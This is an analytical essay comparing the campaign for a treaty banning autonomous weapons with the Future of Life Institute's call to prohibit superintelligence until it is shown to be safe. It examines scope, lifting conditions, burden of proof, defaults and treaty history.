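# Banning killer robots outright and halting superintelligence until it is proven safe: two forms of prohibition compared

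## The two demands and the terms for comparing them

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty "banning autonomous weapon systems that do not allow for meaningful human control", along with all systems that use sensors to target people. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly backs it. Both groups ask governments to forbid a technology, but only the superintelligence signatories set conditions for lifting the ban.

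The weapons coalition formed in October 2012 and went public in 2013. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, it now has more than 300 member organisations, including Human Rights Watch, which had earlier campaigned against landmines and blinding lasers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, published its statement in October 2025 with backers who agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. The two groups overlap slightly. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Beatrice Fihn, a signatory, both criticised governments in November 2026 for moving too slowly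 on autonomous weapons.

### The terms

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general description of a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts some familiar equipment as autonomous weapons, including mines and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). Autonomous weapons do not need AI. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves and software that helps a human officer choose targets.

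*Meaningful human control* is the degree of human judgement that campaigners want the law to require over the use of force. Its exact content is disputed. Stop Killer Robots wants users to understand both how the weapon works and the setting in which they release it, so that they can predict its effects. The campaign considers control missing where nobody can limit the place or duration of an attack, or where the mission can change without human approval. Diplomats have settled for now on a different phrase. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a means of ensuring compliance with international law, above all the law of armed conflict. The change from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" matters because the judgement and control appropriate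 to some contexts could be quite slight.

Those experts meet under the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), the consensus-based UN forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. It has 128 ratifying countries (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), any one of which can block an agreement. The campaign and the Red Cross both want a *two-tier treaty*, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, a narrower demand than the slogan "Ban killer robots" suggests. The Red Cross would ban weapons that target humans and weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would allow the others, with limits on their targets, duration, area and situations of use.

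*Superintelligence* here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This follows the statement's wording, though FLI's announcement said "most" tasks rather than "essentially all". Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that a British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", which concerns power over governments and does not mention cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, makes loss of control part of the definition, describing superintelligence as autonomous swarms "which no human can control".

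The other terms describe prohibitions in general. A *categorical prohibition* is a ban whose text gives no circumstance in which the banned thing becomes permitted. A *conditional moratorium* is a halt whose text states what must happen before it may end. The required event or finding is the *lifting condition*. A halt with an end date is neither. FLI's open letter of March 2023, which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) mentions, asked for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That halt would have ended after six months regardless of what anyone had learned.

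The *judge* is the person, body or procedure that decides whether a lifting condition is met. The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever has this duty loses if the evidence is lacking. The *default* is what the law permits or forbids while nobody has decided.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the superintelligence statement, told FLI that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It is still a conditional moratorium by the definitions above, because it would halt development until stated conditions are met. But Russell's description is partly right, as the comparison with drug approval below shows.

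### Five questions for any prohibition

Anyone who meets a demand for a prohibition, on any subject, can put the same five questions to it.

1. What is forbidden? A law can forbid researching a thing, building it, owning it, selling it or using it, and these are very different laws. The superintelligence statement is aimed at development, so the offence would come before any product existed. Much of the CCW experts' draft concerns use, although one paragraph also tells states to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully.

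2. On what ground? Stop Killer Robots argues that a machine which processes people through sensors reduces them to objects, and it adds practical and legal objections. FLI's concerns run from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. An objection to the act itself leaves little for later evidence to settle, while an objection to a risk leaves a good deal. Neither camp is pure in this respect. The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons is partly a case about what engineers can and cannot yet show, and one signatory of the superintelligence statement, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, calls creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous.

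3. Until when? The answer may be a date, a condition or nothing at all.

4. Who decides? A conditional moratorium needs a judge, and the superintelligence statement appoints none for either of its conditions. A categorical prohibition has no lifting condition and so needs no judge in that sense, but somebody must still decide whether a given object belongs to the banned class. In the CCW draft that job falls to states, which should carry out legal reviews of their own weapons.

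5. What holds if nobody decides? Neither demand is law yet, so the present default is permission, apart from what existing law already forbids (weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, for instance). In November 2026 the CCW's members gave their experts two more years to work out an instrument. As Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. While those talks are stuck, the weapons stay legal. Had a superintelligence moratorium already been in force, a similar deadlock over its conditions would keep the technology illegal. Delay helps whichever side the default favours.

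### Limits of scope and limits of time

A demand for a prohibition can be limited in scope or time. A limit of scope restricts what the law forbids, for example to weapons without meaningful human control. A limit of time restricts how long the ban lasts, for example until scientists agree that the technology is safe.

The demand to ban autonomous weapons is for a permanent ban on some systems. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to make it "prohibited in all circumstances to develop and use" autonomous weapons that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The clause would not cover a system that fires only at missiles or radars, and it makes no provision for lifting the ban at a set date or after a new discovery.

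The superintelligence statement takes the opposite approach. It exempts no government, military purpose or especially careful laboratory, but it allows the prohibition to be lifted later. The contrast is not complete, because the signatories also single out a class of technology. They leave alone AI tools that fall short of superintelligence, some of which FLI expects to bring great benefits.

A ban's exceptions are part of its scope. The CCW draft would let states keep a minimum quantity of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, and would require states to destroy them when they are no longer needed for those purposes. This exception narrows the ban but does not make it a moratorium, because no later finding about the weapons would permit their use in battle.

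A limit of scope can be flexible, as a limit of time can, if it is drawn so that technical progress moves things out of it. Suppose a treaty bans weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and engineers later make one of them predictable. That weapon becomes lawful, subject to whatever rules govern the other tier, although no state has voted to lift the ban and the treaty's text has not changed. The ban that Stop Killer Robots wants on weapons that target people would not loosen in this way, because it would cover those weapons "even when used with human control".

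The same thing can happen with AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on systems that could surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes it. If both features are necessary, a machine that outthinks everyone but cannot resist its off-switch would not be covered. Progress on control would then shrink a ban that has no lifting condition. Under FLI's definition a perfectly obedient superintelligence is still a superintelligence, and nobody could build one until the moratorium ended. (The same proposal would also halt "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator exists, so it contains a conditional moratorium next to its permanent ban.)

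### Drug approval and the ban on torture

Drug approval in the United States shows how the default and the burden of proof work. A company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the default is prohibition. The company has the burden of proof, which it tries to meet with clinical trials, and the FDA judges the evidence. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even though nobody has shown that it does harm.

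Torture is also forbidden by default, but no agency takes applications for permission to use it. The UN Convention against Torture rules out any justification from "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency. Even excellent evidence that torture extracts reliable information would not bring a government closer to permission, because the law does not make permission depend on evidence. The only burden of proof arises in court, where a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed torture.

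The default and the burden of proof are easy to confuse, but American drug law shows the difference. Under the 1938 statute, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, but its application normally took effect after sixty days if the agency did nothing. Since the 1962 amendments, the drug has had to wait for the agency's approval. The manufacturer had the burden of supplying evidence under both rules, but the default changed from allowing the drug to keeping it off the market. For dietary supplements, the burden falls on the US government, which must prove that a product is unsafe to have it condemned on that ground. If the government lacks the evidence, the product stays on sale.

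The superintelligence demand resembles drug approval, which is roughly Russell's point. Prohibition is the default, and it stays in place if the evidence of safety never arrives. The analogy is limited in several ways. Drug law specifies who decides and deals with products one at a time, whereas FLI's conditions would open or close a whole field. No drug needs strong public support before it can go on sale. Companies may also test unapproved drugs on volunteers under supervision, while a prohibition on *developing* superintelligence would apparently require proof of safety without tests of the finished system.

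The demand to ban weapons that target people calls for an outright prohibition, like the ban on torture. The regulated tier of a two-tier treaty is neither an outright prohibition nor a prohibition until safety is proven, because a state could field the weapons in that tier without an outside body's approval, as long as it followed the rules.

### "Permanent" describes the wording

A categorical prohibition is written as permanent, but it can still be repealed. Parliament could repeal a British statute banning superintelligence at any time. Even a constitutional ban can be repealed. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks in the United States and set no condition for lifting the ban. It came into force in January 1920, and a later amendment repealed it in December 1933.

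Most arms treaties allow withdrawal. A state can leave the CCW, or any one of its protocols, on a year's notice. The Red Cross cites the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent for banning some autonomous weapons. That treaty commits its parties "never under any circumstances" to use such mines, but it also lets them withdraw on six months' notice. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland used that clause, citing the threat from Russia. The torture ban is harder to escape, because states recognise it as binding even on governments that have signed no treaty against torture.

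A ban can also be weakened without being repealed. The CCW experts' draft leaves room to modify its description of an autonomous weapon later and to exclude certain types of system. A future meeting could therefore exempt a weapon from the ban without changing the wording of any prohibition.

Conditional moratoria are just as easy to abandon. A legislature that had promised to wait for scientific consensus could drop the promise the following year, even if consensus were still far off. A government that wants to end the restriction without violating it can try to meet the condition of a conditional moratorium, but under a categorical prohibition it has to repeal the law, leave the treaty or persuade the other parties to amend it.

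## Ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons

About ten years before FLI asked for a six-month pause in AI training, campaigners and UN officials were debating whether to ban autonomous weapons or only halt them. Human Rights Watch began the debate in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report asking states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. Five months later a UN official proposed a moratorium, which campaigners for a ban also supported.

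### A moratorium that both sides supported

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. His 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* recommended that every state halt at least the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of autonomous weapons until states had agreed on an international framework for the weapons' future.

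Heyns's proposed moratorium was conditional on agreement about a framework, not on proof of safety. The framework could have been anything from a permanent ban to a set of rules for use. He wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields to propose one and report within a year. Each state would have declared its own moratorium, so each would have judged for itself whether the framework existed. His list of activities to halt does not include research, although *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, a note by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes the proposal as a moratorium on development.

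Heyns wanted the pause early because people know little about the risks of a new weapon before somebody develops it, and once it exists, those with a stake in it may be strong enough to prevent controls. He thought 2013 might be the best time for a pause.

Stop Killer Robots' *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* urged all countries to adopt the moratorium. Human Rights Watch (2013) also welcomed the UN report, while insisting that a human being must always make the decision to use lethal force against another. Neither organisation gave anything up by doing so, because both hoped for a ban and the moratorium would have stayed in place until they got one.

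Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, supported the same moratorium but opposed a ban. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it cannot identify a target. It does not become angry or frightened. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have led the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If such robots did spare civilians, Arkin thought, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

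By his own account, his evidence was slight. It was a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. But his case for a moratorium required only that nobody had yet shown that the robots could not work.

Arkin set out his conditions more exactly in a later exchange, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, in Communications of the ACM. He wanted a moratorium at least until people had agreed on definitions and determined whether the technology could bring humanitarian benefits. If it could not, he would not object to a ban. Evidence could therefore lead to Arkin's moratorium being lifted or replaced by a ban, whereas only a political agreement could end Heyns's. Arkin seems to have overlooked this difference when he endorsed Heyns, since he described the UN proposal as a way to ensure that the technology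 meets international standards before anyone considers deploying it.

Arkin's version also has a difficulty. He supported halting both "development and deployment" until robots could outperform soldiers, but in the same article he called for a vigorous research programme to achieve that. He presumably counted building and testing prototypes as research. If a moratorium stopped that work, nobody could gather the evidence needed to end it.

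### Other proposals for a halt

People on both sides of the debate have used "moratorium" loosely. In November 2012 a US Department of Defense directive barred the development and fielding of certain autonomous weapons unless officials followed special approval procedures. Heyns called this "a form of moratorium" and Arkin a quasi-moratorium. The directive was closer to a licensing rule, since the department judged its own applications and could grant the first approval without waiting for any outside condition to be met.

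Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist, argued in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* that the department should have gone further and declared a five-year moratorium on deployment in its directive. He also wanted an executive order establishing the permanent principle that machines cannot make life and death decisions, and he hoped that NATO and then other states would adopt it. He intended the five years to allow time for diplomacy and did not expect new evidence to settle the moral question.

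In 2019 Arkin joined another attempt, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, written by experts with a range of views on autonomous weapons, including Stuart Russell, who supports a ban. The paper recommended a time-limited moratorium on weapons that target people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. Like the six-month pause FLI later called for, this moratorium would end after a set time rather than when a condition is met. That makes it easier for people who disagree about a ban to sign together, since nobody has to say what would count as success. But when the time runs out, the weapons are permitted again by default and the argument restarts.

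*False Rubicons*, a law review article critical of the campaign, also proposes a moratorium limited to weapons designed primarily to kill people. So critics of a general ban have twice identified these weapons as the ones most in need of a halt.

The Holy See wants autonomous weapons banned strictly on principle, whether or not the machines improve. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Vatican diplomats have called for a moratorium to keep the weapons out of use while states work towards a treaty banning them.

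### Accuracy and dignity as grounds for a ban

Sharkey (2018) sorts objections to autonomous weapons into doubts about whether the technology can comply with the law, moral objections to the absence of human judgement, and fears about consequences such as instability and more frequent wars. The choice between a ban and a moratorium depends mainly on which of these objections would still hold if the machines improved.

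A *contingent ground* for a ban is one that future facts could remove. The best known is the claim by critics that machines cannot follow two rules of the law of armed conflict. One rule requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The other, called proportionality, forbids attacks that are expected to cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the military advantage.

Distinction is difficult for a machine because sensors cannot measure whether someone is a civilian. Heyns gave the example of a civilian holding a large piece of metal, whom a machine would have to tell apart from a fighter in plain clothes. Proportionality looks harder still, because lawyers explain it with phrases such as "good faith" and "reasonable military commander". Heyns nevertheless thought that a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply.

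A *principled ground* for a ban is that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022). He also argues that existing law implicitly requires a human to make that decision. If he is right, every death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary, and so unlawful, however well the machine chose its target. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, likewise bases the case for a ban on moral principles that governments may not reinterpret when military technology changes.

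Heyns carefully separated the two grounds. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill if they complied with the law and demonstrably saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no degree of technical competence could justify deploying them. Among the reasons he gave for thinking it wrong was that someone should have to deliberate before taking a life and then bear responsibility for it. He also compared the weapons to a mechanised pesticide. But his formal recommendation left the answer to the international process, which is why a moratorium suited him.

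### Whether better machines would end the case for a ban

The different objections to autonomous weapons seem to match the two forms of prohibition. If a weapon's only fault is that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, then a weapon that can is acceptable. On this view, someone who objects on that ground alone should ask for a moratorium until machines can do so, and only someone who objects to autonomous weapons in principle should ask for a ban.

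Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists who support a ban, warn the campaign in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) against relying on the argument that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. They agree that this is true of present and foreseeable machines and think a technical solution is unlikely, but opponents of a ban already point out that one is possible. An argument with what they call "a possible expiration date" draws the campaign into endless disputes about what engineers might achieve. It could also lead to mere restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only on the high seas, where there are few civilians.

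The inference is sound for distinction taken by itself but less secure as a general rule. One reason comes from Rosert and Sauer, who describe how campaigners won the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions by presenting both weapons as indiscriminate, an objection that depends on facts that could change. Yet the landmine treaty sets no condition for lifting the ban, and it covers even mines that switch themselves off after a set time.

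States can have good reasons for an outright ban that depend on circumstances rather than principle. A rule that allows acceptable versions of a weapon requires someone to identify them, and an army under pressure will judge its own weapons leniently. An outright ban leaves it less to interpret. But this argument assumes that states would judge badly or dishonestly if the rule left the judgement to them. A government that trusted an international inspectorate to judge instead could accept everything the campaign says about today's machines and still prefer a moratorium.

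Human Rights Watch's case for a pre-emptive ban depends largely on timing. Its *Making the Case* (2016) pressed for a ban while military technology was still moving towards full autonomy, and Human Rights Watch (2020) warned that the technology would outpace diplomacy unless states began negotiating soon. States set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had put them to general use. The danger of waiting is a reason to prohibit early, but it gives little guidance on how long the prohibition should last, and Heyns used the same danger to argue for a moratorium.

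Some contingent grounds for a ban become stronger as machines improve. Russell thinks the focus on accidental attacks on civilians is "a strategic mistake". In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he explains that he is worried about scale. Weapons that need no human operators would let a few people launch a very large number of them, and better target recognition would make them kill more effectively. Heyns had a related worry that governments would use armed robots against their own citizens, since a robot does not question orders or join a coup. Both worries are predictions about consequences, so evidence could in principle refute them, but improvements in accuracy would not.

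Other contingent objections do not depend on what the machines can do. Heyns took seriously the possibility that nobody could properly answer for a robot's killings. A commander may not understand the software, and perhaps no single engineer understands the whole weapon. He thought that if responsibility proved impossible to assign, the weapon should be unlawful for that reason alone. Yet he also listed remedies that legislators could adopt without any advance in robotics, such as naming a responsible person before each use, fitting recording devices and reviewing every lethal incident.

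Which form of prohibition a contingent ground supports depends on what it is contingent on, and on whether anyone could reliably tell when that had changed. Heyns's answer to the second question resembles drug approval. He put the onus on those who want to deploy autonomous weapons to show that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted", and he said that considerable proof would be needed. This requirement was separate from the condition for ending his moratorium, so even if states had agreed on a framework that allowed some weapons, those who wanted to deploy them would still have had to justify each specific use.

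### The dignity argument and its critics

Rosert and Sauer advise the campaign to put human dignity first. They argue that a machine that kills a person reduces the victim to a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life. This objection applies to soldiers as much as to civilians, whereas arguing that machines cannot tell the two apart implies that attacks on soldiers are fine as long as the machine identifies them correctly. The dignity argument is also more durable, because better software would not answer it.

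The meaning of the dignity argument is less clear, and Ariadna Pop questions it directly in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Some writers appeal to Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object, but much of what soldiers lawfully do to each other seems to fall short of that standard. Rosert and Sauer reply that vagueness is normal in this area. The laws of war already depend on "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering", which nobody has defined precisely either. This is a fair defence of using the word "dignity" in a treaty, but it does less to show that autonomous weapons violate dignity and that other weapons do not.

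Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but her main criticism is that other weapons and technologies offend in the same ways. She therefore advises campaigners to use several kinds of objection rather than dignity alone. Kahn adds that justifying a total ban would require identifying a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. Supporters of a ban have not agreed on one.

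A blunter objection is that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer give two answers. The first, borrowed from Asaro, is that a death without an intentional human decision behind it is meaningless and arbitrary. The second is that if no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed, a society may stop caring about the deaths it causes. The second answer is easier to believe, but it is a prediction about how societies behave and could turn out to be false. Their case therefore rests partly on a contingent claim, which they built it to avoid.

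Rosert and Sauer call delegating the decision to kill *mala in se*, evil in itself, and cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow's own conclusion in *Robots and Respect* (2016) was more guarded. He argued that using autonomous weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but he thought this argument was strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool with which soldiers kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends on what people take respect to require, which is partly a matter of convention. Sparrow still thought this was enough to justify prohibition. But conventions can change, so if the robot is only a tool, the dignity argument for a ban could weaken over the decades as people grew used to the weapons, although no laboratory result would weaken it.

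Arkin's argument is the strongest challenge to the principled case for a ban. If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and those civilians would never have consented to die for the dignity of combatants. Rosert and Sauer say that dignity makes the case against the weapons more resilient to arguments from consequences. It does, in the sense that someone who holds the principle need not change their mind when estimates of civilian deaths change. But the principle can't settle whether they should still hold it if a ban would mean more civilian deaths, and nobody yet knows how many more, if any, there would be.

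### From a ban to a two-tier treaty

Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes the campaign's early demand that states "preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" that could select and attack targets without any human intervention. In the same piece, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected that critics were presenting a false choice between a total ban and no law at all. They proposed national regulation together with shared international standards.

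The simple demand for a ban had a problem of scope, because weapons that select and attack targets by themselves already existed. Arkin pointed to the Patriot missile system, anti-tank mines and Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. According to *False Rubicons*, armed forces have had such systems since 1980, and the campaign could not specify which of them its ban would include. Few governments would give up a ship's last defence against missiles, and the campaigners' arguments about civilians and dignity hardly applied to such a weapon.

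One supporter of a ban, writing in Communications of the ACM, called autonomy a set of features that manufacturers can add to most weapons. This makes it different from a landmine, which is a type of object. Heyns anticipated this problem in 2013, when he reported expert advice that rules for such mixed technologies should perhaps focus on how people use them and for what purpose.

Campaigners defined the weapons they wanted banned by their lack of human control. In July 2015, FLI published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the letter's call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Ten years later, FLI asked for a conditional halt to superintelligence. The weapons letter sets no condition for lifting the ban,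 but many weapons fall outside it because it covers only those that are offensive and beyond meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch and its allies then began to work out the contents of a treaty. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued that targeting people was itself a reason to prohibit an autonomous weapon, and that such weapons needed a separate prohibition. Diplomats had been discussing "lethal" autonomous weapons, which left unclear whether they meant only weapons aimed at people or also weapons aimed at vehicles and equipment.

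*Stopping Killer Robots*, a 2021 guide for policymakers from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, combined these ideas. It called for a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on weapons that target people and on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and further duties to ensure control over all the rest. This is essentially the two-tier treaty the campaign wants today.

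The prohibition on targeting people closely follows Rosert and Sauer's advice. But they had also feared that too much attention to civilians would lead to restrictions instead of a comprehensive ban, and the campaign now requests restrictions for weapons aimed at objects.

### Why the ban on targeting people is the most categorical part

Stop Killer Robots' clause on targeting people is the most far-reaching part of its programme because it would apply even to weapons under human control. A manufacturer might be able to meet the campaign's other objections, which concern the lack of a human decision or effects that nobody can foresee. But this clause would ban even a fully predictable weapon that attacked only in a small area for ten minutes, with a trained officer supervising throughout, if its sensors picked out people.

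The clause also leaves less to interpret, because nobody has to decide how much human control is enough. An engineer can usually tell from a weapon's design whether its target profile describes a person or a radar.

The campaign calls for an outright ban, but one of its reasons depends on a flaw that engineers might reduce. In its 2021 guide, it objected that the weapons turn people into data for a machine to sort and attack, and that the data may be biased. Reducing the bias would weaken the second objection, but the first would apply even to a flawless system and is enough to support the ban.

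The clause may be too narrow for the principle behind it. An autonomous missile that recognises tanks by their heat kills the people inside them, but neither the campaign nor the Red Cross would ban it for targeting people, since its sensors look for a vehicle. Rosert and Sauer hold that leaving a decision to kill to an algorithm is wrong in itself, whoever the victim is. If they are right, the tank's crew has the same complaint as a soldier on foot. The campaign can reply that it objects to sensing and sorting *people*, and the missile sorts only vehicles. That reply makes the boundary of the ban coherent, but it relies on a narrower principle than the one in Asaro's and Heyns's arguments, which was about the decision to kill.

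### How "meaningful human control" lets judgement back in

The campaign's other prohibition, on weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, is also worded categorically. But somebody would have to decide whether each weapon allows meaningful control, and that decision would determine what is permitted, much as a lifting condition does in a moratorium.

The campaign's 2021 guide defines "meaningful" human control as the degree of control needed to reduce operational and ethical hazards and to let existing law apply in substance. How much control that requires depends on the weapon, its user's training and the place of use, so people who agree on the definition can disagree about a particular case. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* treats meaningful human control as the movement's central goal but still raises the question "What exactly are we banning,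 and when?"

Arkin and Heyns disagreed about whether an override gives people meaningful control of a weapon. Arkin suggested that designers include a way to override the robot while it is running, to ensure meaningful human control, "something everyone wants". Heyns was doubtful because a machine may act within nanoseconds, on information its supervisor cannot see. He thought that in such cases the human was in practice out of the loop. The same treaty text could therefore permit a weapon with an override button under Arkin's view but ban it under Heyns's.

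Technical change can move a weapon across this line, as it can with a ban on unpredictable weapons. The guide describes some systems as "intrinsically incapable" of meaningful control, but a manufacturer could add a timer and a geographical boundary to a weapon that lacked them, so a later model might allow such control.

As in the CCW draft, the state that wants the weapon would most likely judge whether it meets the control requirement. Article 36, the treaty rule after which the disarmament group is named, already requires the treaty's parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Heyns described these reviews as "internal introspection, not external inspection". They depend on good faith, and states need not publish the results. A government that applied a control requirement in this way would both provide the evidence about its own weapon and decide whether the weapon complied.

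The prohibition would still be useful. A state that wrongly approved one weapon would have broken the rule in one case, and other states could object to that weapon without reopening the treaty. If the judge of a moratorium is wrong about its lifting condition, everything the moratorium covered becomes lawful at once. A treaty that allows any autonomous weapons also cannot avoid relying on judgement. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) puts the requirement of human control at the centre of the law, as a duty that states should codify. Such a duty could last indefinitely while the weapons that satisfied it changed.

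### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes nearly the same position as the campaign, including an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The clearest difference is in the second prohibition. The campaign would ban weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, while the Red Cross would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The Red Cross's test is narrower and more empirical. A weapon could be predictable and still leave its user with too little say over an attack to satisfy the campaign. The Red Cross deals with that possibility mainly through its rules for weapons it would regulate rather than ban, which would also require human supervision with the ability to intervene. Its prohibition on unpredictable weapons therefore depends more on facts that could change than the campaign's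 does.

The Red Cross presents its opposition to autonomous weapons that target people as a matter of principle. In October 2023, its president and the UN secretary-general issued a joint appeal, quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, that called the targeting of humans by autonomous machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. The CCW's members missed that deadline when they gave their experts two more years in November. The appeal also asks for a ban on machines that can take lives "without human involvement". Read alone, that phrase might permit a weapon that targets people under human supervision. The Red Cross's draft treaty clause would not permit such a weapon, because it bans weapons according to what they target, with no exception for human supervision.

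## How the demands on frontier AI word their conditions

Demands to halt frontier AI, the most capable systems that companies have built or are building, range from a pause of at least six months to a permanent ban with prison sentences. Most set conditions for resuming development. The terms depend on whether a demand uses "until" or "not before", and whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or".

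### The open letter of March 2023

FLI's 2023 letter, which most people remember as a call for a six-month pause, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". Senator Sanders quoted this main passage of the letter in the findings of his U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The letter set no maximum and named no event that would end the pause, so a laboratory that resumed training in the seventh month would have fully complied.

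The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not state how long a government moratorium should last or what would end it.

To justify the pause, the signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, create nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. They also said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. But the pause they proposed was voluntary and had only a minimum length, so those same leaders would decide when to resume.

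The letter's standard of safety was that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. But the signatories did not ask for the pause to last until anyone had that confidence. If they had, they would have been demanding a conditional moratorium.

### "Not lifted before"

In a single sentence, the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

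"Not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the prohibition. A government could keep the prohibition even after scientists agreed and the public approved, without contradicting the signatories' demand. Hardin, announcing the statement for FLI, paraphrased it as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". "Until" suggests that the prohibition would end once the conditions were met, which is a weaker demand.

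The word "and" means that both conditions must hold. The prohibition would stay if nearly all scientists thought superintelligence safe but the public did not want it, or if the public were enthusiastic but scientists were divided.

Hardin's paraphrase also differs from the statement by requiring the technology to *be* safe, whereas the statement requires scientists to *agree* that its development will be safe. A method of building superintelligence could be safe for years before most scientists accepted it, and the prohibition would continue until they did. Scientists could also agree and be wrong, which would satisfy the scientific condition while the danger remained. But an outsider can check whether scientists agree more easily than whether a machine that nobody has yet built will be safe. The scientists must also expect development to be controllable, so a machine that they expected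 to do no harm but could not control would not meet the condition.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met, what counts as "broad" or "strong", or whether the prohibition should be a treaty or a set of national laws. These omissions are normal in a one-sentence petition, but anyone turning it into law would have to supply the missing details.

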